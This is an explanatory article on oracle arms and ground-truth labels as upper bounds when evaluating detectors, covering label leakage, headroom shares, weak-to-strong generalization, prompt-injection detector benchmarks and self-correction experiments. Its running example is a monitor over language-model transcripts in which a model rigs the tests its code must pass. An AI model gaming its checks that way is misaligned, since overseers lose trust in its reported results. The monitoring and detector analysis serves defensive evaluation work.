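# Oracle baselines in the evaluation of detectors: using ground-truth labels as an upper bound

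## What an oracle arm is and where the labels enter

A detector examines an item, such as a transcript, a network connection or a card payment, and either raises an alarm or does not. Researchers usually evaluate several detectors side by side, and each system or condition in the comparison is called an arm. An oracle arm receives correct answers that no detector in real use would have. Evaluators include it to see how well detection could work at best.

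Suppose an operator has 1,000 transcripts of a language model at work, and 20 of them contain misbehaviour, such as the model rigging the tests that its code had to pass. Human reviewers have read every transcript and marked it as misbehaviour or harmless. Their marks are the ground-truth labels, which the evaluation treats as correct even though reviewers can make mistakes. The base rate, which is the share of transcripts that contain misbehaviour, is 2%.

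The detector gives every transcript a score from 0 to 100. The operator picks a threshold, and each transcript that scores above it sets off an alarm. The results might look like this at two thresholds:

| Threshold | Alarms | Real cases flagged | Harmless cases flagged | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 65 | 15 of 20 | 50 of 980 | 75% | 5.1% | 23% |
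| 90 | 14 | 9 of 20 | 5 of 980 | 45% | 0.5% | 64% |

The true-positive rate, also called recall, is the share of real cases that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, and precision is the share of alarms that are real. Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If only one transcript in 1,000 contained misbehaviour and the detector kept the same two rates at threshold 70, its precision would fall from 23% to about 1.5%, because nearly all the alarms would come from the much larger number of harmless transcripts.

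Another measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not require a threshold. It is the share of pairs, each made of one misbehaving and one harmless transcript, in which the misbehaving transcript has the higher score. The 20 misbehaving and 980 harmless transcripts make 19,600 pairs, so if the misbehaving one scores higher in 18,032 of them, the AUROC is 92 on a scale of 0 to 100. Lu and Yan (2026), in *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?*, give ties half credit, so a detector that guesses scores 50. A high AUROC means that some threshold would separate the two groups fairly well, but the operator cannot tell which one from the AUROC alone.

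In an oracle arm, labels enter the system under evaluation. Using labels only to compute the score does not make an arm an oracle arm, since all of these numbers require them. Lu and Yan make this point about their own protocols, which all need labels for the final score but differ in whether labels also guide the choice of model. Labels can enter the system in five places.

### Five places where labels can enter

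The most direct method is to use the labels as the detector's output. The arm flags the 20 marked transcripts and nothing else. Its true-positive rate is 100% and its false-positive rate is zero by construction, so its detection score is uninformative. Evaluators build such an arm to measure what happens after detection, for instance how many mistakes a language model corrects when told exactly which of its answers are wrong.

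The evaluator can also use labels as training data, fitting a classifier to labelled transcripts from the same source as the test set or, in the extreme case, to the test transcripts themselves. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), which deals with how to allocate human annotation among items, includes an oracle arm that uses the same class of model as the ordinary arm but fits it to the evaluation data.

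Labels that enter through tuning are easier to overlook, because the finished detector contains none. The evaluator tries many thresholds, checkpoints (saved states of a model during training) or settings, and keeps whichever does best on the test set. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) did this openly in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, using a word-overlap measure that marks an answer as a hallucination when it resembles the reference answer too little. They moved the threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, kept the value that agreed best with human labels on the whole evaluation set, and presented the result as an optimistic upper bound that nobody could deploy. The selection gain is the rise in a reported score from tuning on test labels.

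A detection system may also have several stages, and the evaluator can give labels to just one of them. In the transcript example, a cheap filter might choose 100 transcripts for a stronger model to read. An oracle filter would include all 20 real cases in those 100, but the stronger model would still have to recognise them. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* describes a similar oracle for annotation, which uses each item's actual label to calculate the gain from annotating it. The paper argues that part of this oracle's advantage comes from randomness in the labels, which no predictor could recover.

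That objection has numbers behind it. On two datasets of emotional dialogue, one and the same policy recovered 35–41% of the advantage of the oracle that sees each label, and 83–93% of the advantage of the model fitted on the evaluation data. A reader who saw only the lower figures would think the policy had a long way to go. Headroom, the difference between an oracle arm's score and a stated baseline's, thus depends on where the labels went in, and "share of the oracle recovered" means little until the evaluator says which oracle. (The paper does not treat the fitted model as a deployable upper bound either, since it too has seen the answers.)

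Finally, labels can enter through a scoring rule that changes the detector's alarms before counting them. The best-known example is point adjustment, used in time-series anomaly detection, where an anomaly is often a stretch of many consecutive points. If the detector flags any point in an anomalous stretch, the rule counts every point in that stretch as flagged. This requires labels, because only they show where the stretch begins and ends. The rationale, which is fair, is that one alert may be enough for a timely reaction. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) gives an example in which point adjustment raises recall from 0.2 to 0.79 and F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) from 0.32 to 0.85 with no change to the detector.

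The rule inflates scores most when anomalies are long. A program that flags 1% of points at random has about a 95% chance of hitting a 300-point anomaly at least once, and it gets credit for all 300 points if it does. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, recalls that Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that random scores can earn a near-perfect F1 this way, and tests the metrics that researchers have proposed as replacements. None of the replacements was easy to game with a single random run on any of six benchmarks. Some failed when the random detector could make several attempts and report only its best. With affiliation-F1, three attempts were enough for the random detector to reach 90% of the best real detector's score on a quarter of the series. Picking the best attempt is again tuning on test labels, so a sound scoring rule gives no protection if labels have already entered elsewhere.

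### The test for a deployable arm

A deployable arm uses only information available when the detector would have to decide. Checking an arm means listing every input it uses before deciding, specifying the moment of decision, and asking whether an operator would have each input at that moment. For the transcripts, the list might look like this.

| What the arm uses | Would an operator have it when deciding? |
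|---|---|
| The text of the transcript | Yes |
| The internal activations of the model that wrote it | Only if the operator can run or inspect that model |
| A threshold set on last month's transcripts | Yes, if reviewers had finished with them |
| The threshold with the highest F1 on these 1,000 transcripts | No |
| A rule that flags the 20 highest scores | No, because the number 20 comes from the labels |

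The use of labels in the last row is easy to overlook. The rule uses no individual label, but it does use the base rate of the test set, which an operator would have to estimate. Similarly, some anomaly detectors have a setting for the expected share of anomalies, and an evaluator who sets it to the test set's actual share has created a mild form of oracle arm.

This test borrows from the literature on leakage. *Leakage in data mining*, by Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, defines leakage as the introduction of information about the target "that should not be legitimately available to mine from". *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) sorts it into eight types. DataEval's software guide *Data Leakage* groups these under three headings, one of which covers whether the inputs are legitimately available at prediction time. An oracle arm and a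 leaking detector can contain exactly the same information, but the evaluator builds the oracle arm on purpose and labels it as an oracle.

The code is a safer source than the paper for listing where the labels enter. When Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined studies that predict civil wars, they found errors that no reader could have caught from the papers alone. Lu and Yan report a similar gap in UB-GOLD, a benchmark for spotting anomalous graphs such as unusual molecules. Its paper discloses that the researchers tuned settings on test AUROC and calls the results upper bounds, but it does not mention that the shared training code also keeps the checkpoint with the highest test AUROC.

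Whether a measure is an oracle arm also depends on the job. The word-overlap measure that Valjakka and colleagues tested needs a reference answer for every question. Someone labelling a benchmark has those answers, so the measure is deployable for that job once its threshold comes from other data. Their cross-validated version sets the threshold on two thirds of the items and applies it to the remaining third, which gives a reasonable estimate of how the measure would do. A monitor that watches a chatbot's live answers has no reference answers, so for that job the measure is an oracle arm at any threshold.

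### Labels that arrive late

In some fields the operator gets the labels, but not in time. Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, measured the delay in a working fraud system. Investigators had blocked 1% of the fraudulent cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the interval between a decision and its label the blind period.

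Confirmed frauds are legitimate input if the confirmation came before the decision under evaluation. An evaluator can respect this by replaying the payments in order and releasing each label on the day it was confirmed. Splitting the data by payment date, with older payments for training and newer ones for testing, is not strict enough. On the figures above, about 70% of the cards first defrauded yesterday would have no confirmation today, so a detector trained on yesterday's complete labels has used labels that no bank could have given it. The extra labels probably matter, because *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) cites experiments by Parreira and Prati on eleven datasets in which measured performance fell as the label delay grew.

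The same paper points to a harder problem, which is that the labels are a biased sample when the detector's own decisions determine which ones arrive. A bank that refuses a payment may never learn whether it was fraudulent. Releasing labels on the right day does not fix this, so the evaluator also has to withhold the labels that the detector's refusals would have hidden.

Other inputs can also arrive too late for a detector to use. Nguyen and colleagues describe two detectors within one fraud system, one that must act within about a hundred milliseconds while the payment goes through, and one that ranks completed payments for investigators over the following days. More than 90% of the defrauded accounts had at least one further transaction within a day of the first fraud. The slower detector can fairly use those later transactions, but they haven't happened yet when the fast one must act.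 Even the slower detector needs some caution with them, because a card may show no later transactions only because investigators have blocked it, and their absence then reveals the label.

### Labels that an operator could buy

An operator with no labels could pay reviewers to read, say, 100 transcripts. An arm tuned on such a sample is deployable if the sample is separate from the test set and the evaluator states its size. For a fair comparison, every competing arm should get the same sample. Lu and Yan cite one graph-anomaly study, MUSE, that tuned every method it compared on a small labelled set of this kind.

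The labelled sample used for tuning has to be as small as the one an operator would pay for. At a base rate of 2%, 100 transcripts contain two positive cases on average, and about 13% of such samples contain none. A threshold based on two cases will vary widely from sample to sample, and the evaluation should show that variation. Tuning on 1,000 labelled transcripts and calling this "a little labelled data" would hide it.

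Paying for true labels can also undermine the claim that an evaluation is meant to support. *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (2026) discusses methods that learn from ambiguous labels to save the cost of exact ones. Papers in that field often choose between models by "oracle accuracy", which is accuracy against the true labels, and the review points out that having true labels contradicts the reason for using the methods. As a compromise, it allows one check against the true labels for each combination of settings, at the last checkpoint. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025) makes a similar criticism of work on methods that learn from known positives and many unlabelled items. The traditional form of that problem has no labelled negatives, so nobody could calculate oracle accuracy, yet papers use it widely.

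Whether an arm counts as an oracle arm depends on what the detector is claimed to need. A detector claimed to work with 100 labelled transcripts can use that many without its arm becoming an oracle arm. But if the claim is that the detector needs no examples of misbehaviour, an arm tuned on even a few is an oracle arm with respect to that claim, however cheap the labels were.

### Other things called oracles

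The word "oracle" has two unrelated uses in this literature. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in plain language about another model's activations, the internal numbers that model computes as it processes text. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tested theirs on models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, tested four activation oracles on the same task and found that they were correct on 17% to 65% of samples.

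An activation oracle is a fallible detector that isn't given the correct answers for the cases it judges. Anyone with access to the other model's activations can potentially deploy it. It can also legitimately be tuned on labels obtained separately. Torrielli and colleagues needed only five labelled secret words to tune one of their methods for estimating how confident an activation oracle should be. A row marked "oracle" in a results table could therefore mean a detector of this kind, whose score reflects real performance, or an arm that is given the labels, whose score is an upper bound.

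In software engineering, a test oracle is whatever decides whether a program's output is correct. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term to work by William Howden in 1978. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, give the example of a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. The function returns false for 1900, and an oracle is needed to confirm that false is correct. Barr and colleagues also define a "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer, which they say nobody can know outside trivial cases. An oracle arm most closely resembles this ideal oracle, but it has only the reviewers' labels, including any errors they made.

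The two senses come closest in work on self-driving cars. *Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects* (Hoss, 2023) uses "test oracle" for the procedure that compares a car's detections with reference data and sorts them into true positives, false positives and misses. The procedure involves choices, such as how strictly to match detections to the reference data. If the car detects only the rear end of a truck, a strict rule can count one missed truck and one false alarm, although the car has found the part that matters for its driving. A test oracle is part of the scoring, and every evaluation of a detector has one, including those with no oracle arm.

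## What the arm is for, and when it is a true upper bound

Evaluators build oracle arms for four purposes: to measure how much a detector could improve, to find which part of a system limits its performance, to show that a target is out of reach, and to work out how useful any detector could be before anyone builds one. In all four cases, they treat the oracle arm's score as an upper bound. The score is an upper bound by construction for some oracle arms but only an estimate of one for others.

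### Measuring headroom

A gain is hard to judge alone. A rise from 60 to 72 might be most of what was possible or a small part of it. Dividing the gain by the headroom turns it into a share:

**share of headroom recovered = (deployable − baseline) / (oracle − baseline)**

Suppose the baseline scores 60, the deployable arm 72 and the oracle arm 90. The detector has then recovered 12 of the 30 points between the baseline and the oracle, or 40%. If the evaluator had built a different oracle arm that scored 78, the same detector would have recovered 12 of 18 points, or 67%, without being any better.

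Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI made this share prominent in AI safety research with *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They studied how people might supervise models more capable than themselves, using a weak model supervising a strong one as a stand-in. They trained a small model on true labels and took its score as the baseline. They then trained a larger model on the small model's labels for new examples, errors included. For the oracle arm, which they called the strong ceiling, they trained the larger model on true labels instead. They named the share "performance gap recovered", and later work such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the same formula.

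The results differed greatly between tasks. On 22 language classification datasets, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, plain training recovered a median of about 25% of the gap. Adding a training term that reinforced the student's confidence in its own predictions raised this to nearly 80%. For predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, plain training usually recovered only about 10%.

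The share can be used to compare tasks whose raw scores are not comparable, but it hides the size of the gap. Recovering 80% of a 2-point gap is a smaller gain than recovering 10% of a 20-point gap. The share is also unstable when the gap is small. If the baseline scores 60 and the oracle 62, half a point of noise in the detector's score moves the share by 25 percentage points.

The share can also fall below 0 or above 1. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested the method on photographs with 19 kinds of artificial corruption, and on 11 of them the student did worse than its weak supervisor. The share is negative in those cases, which is meaningful because the method did harm. But when the baseline beats the oracle, the denominator is negative and a better detector gets a lower share, so the measure no longer makes sense. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization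 with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats it as invalid in that case.

The baseline needs as much care as the oracle. *Align and Distill* (2024) studies object detectors that are trained with labelled images from one setting, such as clear weather, and must then work in another, such as fog, without labels from it. The usual baseline is trained only on the first setting, and the usual oracle is trained on labelled images from the second. The paper argues that both should be trained with the same general techniques as the methods under test. On one benchmark of foggy street scenes, those techniques alone raised the baseline by 7.2 points, even though its training data included no foggy images, and they raised the oracle too. In the example above, raising the baseline from 60 to 67 would cut the detector's share from 40% to 22% if the oracle stayed the same.

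### Finding the weak component

An evaluator can replace one stage of a system with an oracle and measure how much the final score rises. *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection* (Garrepalli, 2022) applied this to image classifiers that have to detect kinds of objects they were never trained on. In such a detector, a neural network turns the picture into a representation (a list of numbers), and a scoring rule turns the representation into an anomaly score. If the detector does badly, the network may have discarded the information it needed, or the scoring rule may have failed to use it. Garrepalli complained that most papers changed both parts at once, so nobody could tell which had helped.

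The first of Garrepalli's two oracles, oracle anomaly detection, leaves the representation alone and replaces the scoring rule with a classifier trained on labelled examples of known and unknown classes. The second also replaces the representation, by training the network on every class, including those that the ordinary detector treats as unknown. The experiments used two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 (six known classes and four unknown) and CIFAR-100 (80 known and 20 unknown). These are the AUROC scores for the representation that did best:

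| Dataset | Ordinary detector | Oracle scoring rule | Oracle scoring rule and oracle representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.7 | 98.3 | 99.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.4 | 82.8 | 85.7 |

On both datasets, most of the room for improvement is in the scoring rule. Garrepalli concluded that research should focus there, but noted that the score of 82.8 on CIFAR-100 suggests the representation is somewhat weak when there are many classes.

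The CIFAR-10 result depends on which classifier served as the oracle. Garrepalli trained two kinds, and the table gives the better one for each dataset. That was a binary classifier, which only separates known from unknown, on CIFAR-10 and, by a small margin, a classifier that also names the known class on CIFAR-100. With the class-naming classifier, the CIFAR-10 scores are 78.7, 85.1 and 93.3, which leaves more room for improvement in the representation (8.2 points) than in the scoring rule (6.4 points) and reverses the conclusion. The binary classifier is the better guide on CIFAR-10, because its score of 98.3 shows that the information is present in the representation. A low oracle score is weaker evidence that the information is missing, since the classifier may have failed to extract it.

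Even the higher score probably overstates what a better scoring rule could achieve, because the oracle learned from labelled examples of the same unknown classes it later had to flag. A detector in use has no such examples, so some of the 19.6 points on CIFAR-10 may be out of reach whatever scoring rule it uses.

Borji (2020), in *Empirical Upper Bound, Error Diagnosis and Invariance Analysis of Modern Object Detectors*, applied the same approach to detectors that draw a box around each object in a picture and name it. Borji supplied the true boxes and used a strong image classifier, trained on the boxes in the training pictures, only to name the objects. Borji measured average precision, which combines precision at many levels of recall, and averaged it over several thresholds for how much a predicted box must overlap the true one.

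| Dataset | Best detector | True boxes, named by the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 47.9 | 91.6 |
| COCO | 46.9 | 78.2 |
| FASHION (clothing) | 59.7 | 71.2 |

On a fourth dataset, OpenImages, the oracle arm reached 58.9, but Borji knew of no detector scores to compare it with. On COCO, using the true boxes raised the score by about 31 points, and classification errors accounted for the remaining 22 points below a perfect score. The 31-point gain comes from more than better box placement, because the oracle arm also never misses an object or draws a box on empty background.

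### Showing that a target is out of reach

A prompt injection is text that tries to make a language model disregard its instructions. Some operators place a detector in front of the model to block such text. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested these detectors on 1,472 harmless prompts that resemble attacks, such as requests to explain how an attack works. The detector that did best on ordinary test data, with an F1 of 0.988, was a fine-tuned DeBERTa language model. At a threshold of 0.5, it also flagged 38% of the attack-like harmless prompts.

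An operator would first think of raising the threshold. To find out whether any threshold would be good enough, Shire and Kim used the labels of the hard prompts to choose one. They considered only thresholds at which the detector still caught at least half of the attacks, because a detector that almost never raises an alarm has a low false-positive rate but is useless. Their stricter target was a false-positive rate of 5%, but the DeBERTa detector's lowest rate at these thresholds was 15.5%.

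This is strong evidence because the search covered the whole range of thresholds, so an operator without the labels cannot choose a better one for these prompts. If the oracle threshold had met the target, the result would have been much weaker, since it would have shown that a good threshold exists without showing how an operator could find it.

The result applies to only one detector. A second, built on the smaller model DistilBERT, met the 5% target while catching 78.9% of attacks. (Shire and Kim also write that the DeBERTa detector meets a looser 10% target "only at the boundary", which is hard to reconcile with a lowest rate of 15.5%.) The result also depends on what counts as a usable detector. When Shire and Kim required an F1 of at least 0.95 on the ordinary test data, none of their three trained detectors could meet even the 10% target at any threshold in any training run.

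The bound also does not apply to retraining, which changes the scores. Adding 419 harmless prompts about security to the training data cut the DeBERTa detector's false-positive rate at threshold 0.5 from 38% to 18%. Nearly all of the improvement was on prompts written for the benchmark, where the rate fell from 48% to 0.1%. On prompts from public collections, it fell only from 31.4% to 31.0%.

### Working out what any detector could be worth

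An evaluator can sometimes use an oracle before there is a detector to test. Decision analysts call the quantity involved the expected value of perfect information. It is the difference between the cost of the best policy without any information and the cost when the decision-maker knows the truth in every case. If c(a, y) is the cost of taking action a when the truth is y, then

**expected value of perfect information = minₐ E[c(a, y)] − E[minₐ c(a, y)]**

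The operator picks one action for all cases in the first term and the best action for each case in the second. A detector can at best output the true label for every case, so it cannot save more than the difference between the two terms.

Of the 1,000 transcripts from earlier, 20 contain misbehaviour. Suppose each missed case costs the operator $500, reading a transcript costs $5, and a reader always spots the misbehaviour in time to prevent the loss. Without a detector, the operator can read nothing and lose $10,000, or read everything for $5,000. With the true labels, the operator reads only the 20 bad transcripts, for $100. Perfect information is therefore worth $4,900 per 1,000 transcripts, and a detector that costs more than that to run isn't worth using, however accurate it is.

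The value of perfect information has to be measured against the best policy available without a detector. Measuring it against "read nothing" would give $9,900, about twice the true value. The value also depends on the base rate. If only one transcript in 1,000 contained misbehaviour, the best policy without a detector would be to read nothing and lose $500, and perfect information would be worth $495.

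We can apply the same costs to the detector from the earlier example. At threshold 70 it raised 65 alarms and caught 15 of the 20 cases. Reading the alarms costs $325 and the five missed cases cost $2,500, for a total of $2,825. That saves $2,175 compared with reading everything, or 44% of what perfect information would save. At threshold 90 it raised 14 alarms and missed 11 cases, for a total of $5,570, so the operator would do better to ignore the detector and read everything for $5,000.

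### When the ceiling is a real one

An oracle arm gives a true upper bound only if the labels are correct, whatever acts on the verdicts makes the best use of them, and the oracle and detector arms are evaluated with the same metric on the same data.

Labels can contradict each other. Suppose a reviewer has marked one of two identical transcripts as misbehaviour and the other as harmless. A detector that reads only the text must give both the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one. If such pairs make up 10% of the test set, no detector can exceed 95% accuracy. An arm that copies the labels scores 100%, which is still an upper bound, but no detector could reach it.

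Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2025), in *Label Convergence*, estimated the size of this effect in five datasets for recognising objects in images. Label convergence is their term for the highest score achievable given the contradictions in the test annotations. For LVIS, a large and well-studied dataset, they put it between 62.6 and 67.5 points of mean average precision, with 95% confidence. The best models were already at the upper end of that range. Comparing those models with an arm that copies the labels would show more than 30 points of headroom when there may be almost none. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst conclude that the models are capable enough for the task and that researchers should work on cleaner test data.

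Labels can also be consistent but wrong, in which case the oracle arm may actually perform worse than a good detector. Suppose three of the 20 marked transcripts are harmless and the reviewers overlooked three real cases. An arm that copies the labels catches 17 of the 20 real cases. A detector that catches all 20 does better in reality, but measured against the labels it scores 17 of 20 with three false alarms, while the oracle arm gets a perfect score.

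Label errors matter more when the gap the evaluator wants to explain is small. Shire and Kim had 200 of their hard prompts checked, and the first reviewer judged three of them not clearly harmless. Errors at that rate could add about 1.5 points to a false-positive rate, which is far too little to explain why the best threshold reached 15.5% when the target was 5%. If a detector reached 6%, the same errors could account for the entire excess.

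The condition about the use of verdicts matters because many systems respond to alarms by a fixed rule, which may be a bad one. Accurate information can't hurt someone who is free to ignore it, but these systems have to act on every alarm. Suppose the operator's system shuts the model down after each alarm, and each shutdown costs $600. With the true labels there are 20 shutdowns, which cost $12,000. A detector that never raises an alarm costs only the $10,000 in missed cases, so it does better than the oracle arm. The oracle arm's result here is the value of perfect detection combined with a poor response, and a better response would raise the upper bound. The same thing can happen when a language model responds to an alarm by trying to correct its answer, or when a training process penalises whatever a monitor flags.

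For the same reason, an oracle in one stage of a system gives an upper bound only while the other stages stay the same. If a perfect filter passes 20 real cases to a model that recognises 12 of them, the system catches 12. A system with a worse filter and a better model could catch 15.

An oracle threshold gives an upper bound only on the metric used to choose it. The transcript detector has an F1 of 0.35 at threshold 70 and 0.53 at threshold 90. An evaluator who used the test labels to choose between them by F1 would pick 90, which costs the operator $5,570. An ordinary arm that happened to use 70 would have a lower F1 but cost the operator only $2,825.

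In Borji's study, the apparent headroom depended heavily on the choice of metric. The 31-point gap on COCO is based on scores averaged over strict and lenient rules for box overlap. Under the lenient rule alone, which counts a predicted box if its overlap with the true one is at least 50%, the gap was about 10 points. The same change of metric reduced the gap on the clothing dataset from 11.5 points to 0.1. The oracle arm's boxes were exact, so its score was the same under every rule and only the detectors' scores changed.

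A similar problem probably affects Borji's breakdown of errors. Borji took each detector's output and corrected one type of error after another. For the detector FCOS on COCO, removing boxes that matched no object raised the score from 42.8 to 69.6, and then moving misplaced boxes onto their objects raised it to 80.8. Borji concluded that the first type of error mattered most. But the starting score of 42.8 is an average over all the overlap rules, while the corrections use the 50% rule, under which FCOS starts at 62.6. If the later scores also follow that rule, as seems likely, the first correction added 7 points and the second about 11. Misplaced boxes would then have mattered more for this detector.

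The data have to match for the same reason the metric does. Shire and Kim's 15.5% is the lowest rate on their full set of hard prompts. It is not a bound for the prompts from public collections alone, on which the DeBERTa detector raised fewer false alarms to begin with. It applies even less to ordinary traffic, where most harmless prompts look nothing like attacks.

### Why a trained oracle is only an estimate

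An arm that copies the labels gets the highest possible score by definition. Trying every threshold is also certain to find the best one, because a threshold is a single number and the evaluator can check them all. Training a model on the labels offers no such guarantee, because the model has a particular design and sees a limited number of examples, and another model might learn more from them. Its score is therefore only a lower bound on the best score possible with those labels.

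Borji's oracle arm, for example, had the true boxes, but the best ordinary detector still beat it on five categories of clothing, including tunics and blouses, and on three of the 80 COCO categories (snowboards, toothbrushes and toasters). The oracle arm's classifier was poor at naming those clothes. It was also given each object cut out of its surroundings, whereas a detector is given the whole picture. In a separate test on COCO, Borji trained and tested a classifier on boxes enlarged to include some background, and its accuracy rose from 86.7% to as much as 87.7%. The gain is small, but it shows that the background contained useful information that the oracle arm lacked.

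The strong ceiling in weak-to-strong experiments has the same weakness. Burns and colleagues say it intuitively corresponds to "everything the strong model knows", but they measure the result of one way of training on true labels. A better training method could raise it. In their experiments on chatbot replies, the most effective method began by training the model to generate text of the relevant kind, and they gave the ceiling model that extra training too. If they hadn't, the ceiling might have been lower, which would have made the share recovered look larger.

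A trained oracle's score can therefore be too low or too high. It is too low as an upper bound if a better model or training method would get more from the same labels. It may also be too high as a goal, because the labels can contain information that no deployed detector could obtain, as with Garrepalli's examples of the unknown classes. Training several different oracles and taking the highest score reduces the first error but not the second, which depends on the information in the labels.

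## Replacing the detector with the labels

When an evaluator uses ground-truth labels in place of the detector, the results measure only what happens after an alarm. If a language model is told exactly which of its answers are wrong and still can't correct them, a better detector won't help, and researchers should work on correction instead.

### Correcting answers with a perfect stopping rule

In self-correction, a language model answers a question, reviews its answer and then answers again. Kim et al. (2023) and Shinn et al. (2023) reported large gains from this. In both studies, a program compared each answer with the ground-truth label, and the model got another try only if the answer was wrong.

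Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, ran the procedure with and without that rule, allowing up to two rounds of correction. In the arm without labels, the model reviewed every answer and had to decide for itself whether to keep it. The questions came from GSM8K (school maths problems), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts). These are the percentages of correct answers:

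| Model | Dataset | First answer | After correction with labels | After two rounds without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Self-correction helped in all six rows with labels and hurt in all six without them. The GPT-4 figures come from only 100 or 200 questions per dataset, but the GPT-3.5 figures cover all 1,319 maths problems and all 1,221 CommonSenseQA questions.

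Accuracy in the arm with labels cannot fall. The rule freezes every correct answer, and a new attempt at a question the model got wrong can only leave the score unchanged or raise it. Even random guessing would produce a gain. By our own arithmetic, which is not in the paper, guessing would account for most of the rise on CommonSenseQA. Each question has five options. GPT-3.5 got 24.2% of the questions wrong at first, which left four options for each of those. Two blind guesses without repeats would find the right one half the time:

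**75.8 + 24.2 × 2/4 = 87.9**

GPT-3.5 scored 89.7, a gain of 13.9 points. Guessing under the same rule would gain 12.1 points, which is 1.8 points, or about 22 questions, less. The model may have done more than guess, but its gain is very weak evidence of that.

The maths result is more informative, because blind guesses at a number would almost never be right. GPT-3.5 corrected about 35% of its wrong answers there (8.4 of 24.1 points). Some of this probably came from simply trying again, since Huang and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 with a setting that makes its answers vary. They also tested self-consistency, which asks a model the same question several times and takes the most common answer. With a slightly older version of GPT-3.5, which scored 76.7 on a single answer, self-consistency reached 82.5 with three answers and 85.3 with six. Self-consistency needs no labels, so it could be deployed,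 and it did about as well as the oracle arm's 84.3 with a similar number of model calls (two rounds of self-correction take five). The oracle arm's score is therefore an upper bound for this correction procedure only.

On CommonSenseQA, the labels helped mostly by stopping GPT-3.5 from changing answers that were already right. Without them the score fell by 34 points, so the model must have replaced at least 45% of its correct answers with wrong ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant to the question, so asking the model to review its answer pushes it towards another option.

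The wording of that request may have made the results worse. In the published maths examples, GPT-3.5 was prompted to review its answer and find problems with it. With labels, there was always a problem to find, because the program sent back only wrong answers. Without labels, the same prompt was misleading for about three quarters of the questions. Huang and colleagues tried more neutral wordings on two other models. With the best of these, GPT-4-Turbo lost half a point, or one question in 200, on each dataset after two rounds. Llama-2 fell from 64.0 to 43.0 on CommonSenseQA with the same wording. A neutral prompt may therefore be enough to stop a strong model from making its answers worse, but it was not enough for the weaker model.

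The oracle arm also leaves something out. It never raises a false alarm, so it cannot show what a false alarm would do. If we treat the whole correction procedure as one step, the final accuracy is

**A + (1 − A) × r × g − A × f × h**

where A is the accuracy of the first answers, r is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags, and f is the share of correct answers that it flags. The model corrects a share g of the flagged wrong answers and spoils a share h of the flagged correct ones. With labels, r is 1 and f is 0, so the experiment measures g and says nothing about h.

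Suppose h is 20% on the maths problems. A detector that flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.9 to about 81. If it still flagged 80% of the wrong answers but also flagged half of the correct ones, the score would be about 75, slightly lower than without the detector. To measure h, the evaluator has to flag some correct answers on purpose.

### Self-correction without labels in newer models

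Huang and colleagues tested models from 2023. Later work has found that some models can correct errors without labels, but this ability varies widely.

In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had each model start solving a maths problem, then used a different model to insert an error into the partial solution. The first model continued as if the error were its own, with no hint that anything was wrong. On GSM8K, DeepSeek's R1, which its developer trained to reason at length, scored 96.4 without the errors and 89.3 with them. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 96.4 to 43.1, and the small model Command R7B fell from 88.0 to 10.8.

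R1 could notice and repair errors without labels. Silver and colleagues caution that inserted errors may be easier to spot than a model's own. They also inserted an error into every solution they used to test recovery, so their experiment could not measure how often a model makes a correct solution wrong, which was GPT-3.5's main failure.

Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, counted both changes from wrong answers to correct ones and changes from correct answers to wrong ones. They ran six models, the largest of them Gemini 2.0 Flash, through up to five rounds of correction on two sets of questions. When the models wrote their answers freely, accuracy rose in the first round or two and then levelled off or fell, as later revisions replaced correct answers with wrong ones. When the models chose from fixed options, they rarely changed their answers,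 so they kept the correct ones but seldom fixed the wrong ones.

GPT-3.5 did the opposite on CommonSenseQA, where it changed far too many answers. A single accuracy figure after correction does not distinguish these two failures, but they need different remedies. A model that changes too many answers needs a detector with fewer false alarms, while one that leaves wrong answers unchanged needs a detector that flags more of them or a better way of finding new answers.

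### Penalising reward hacking with true labels

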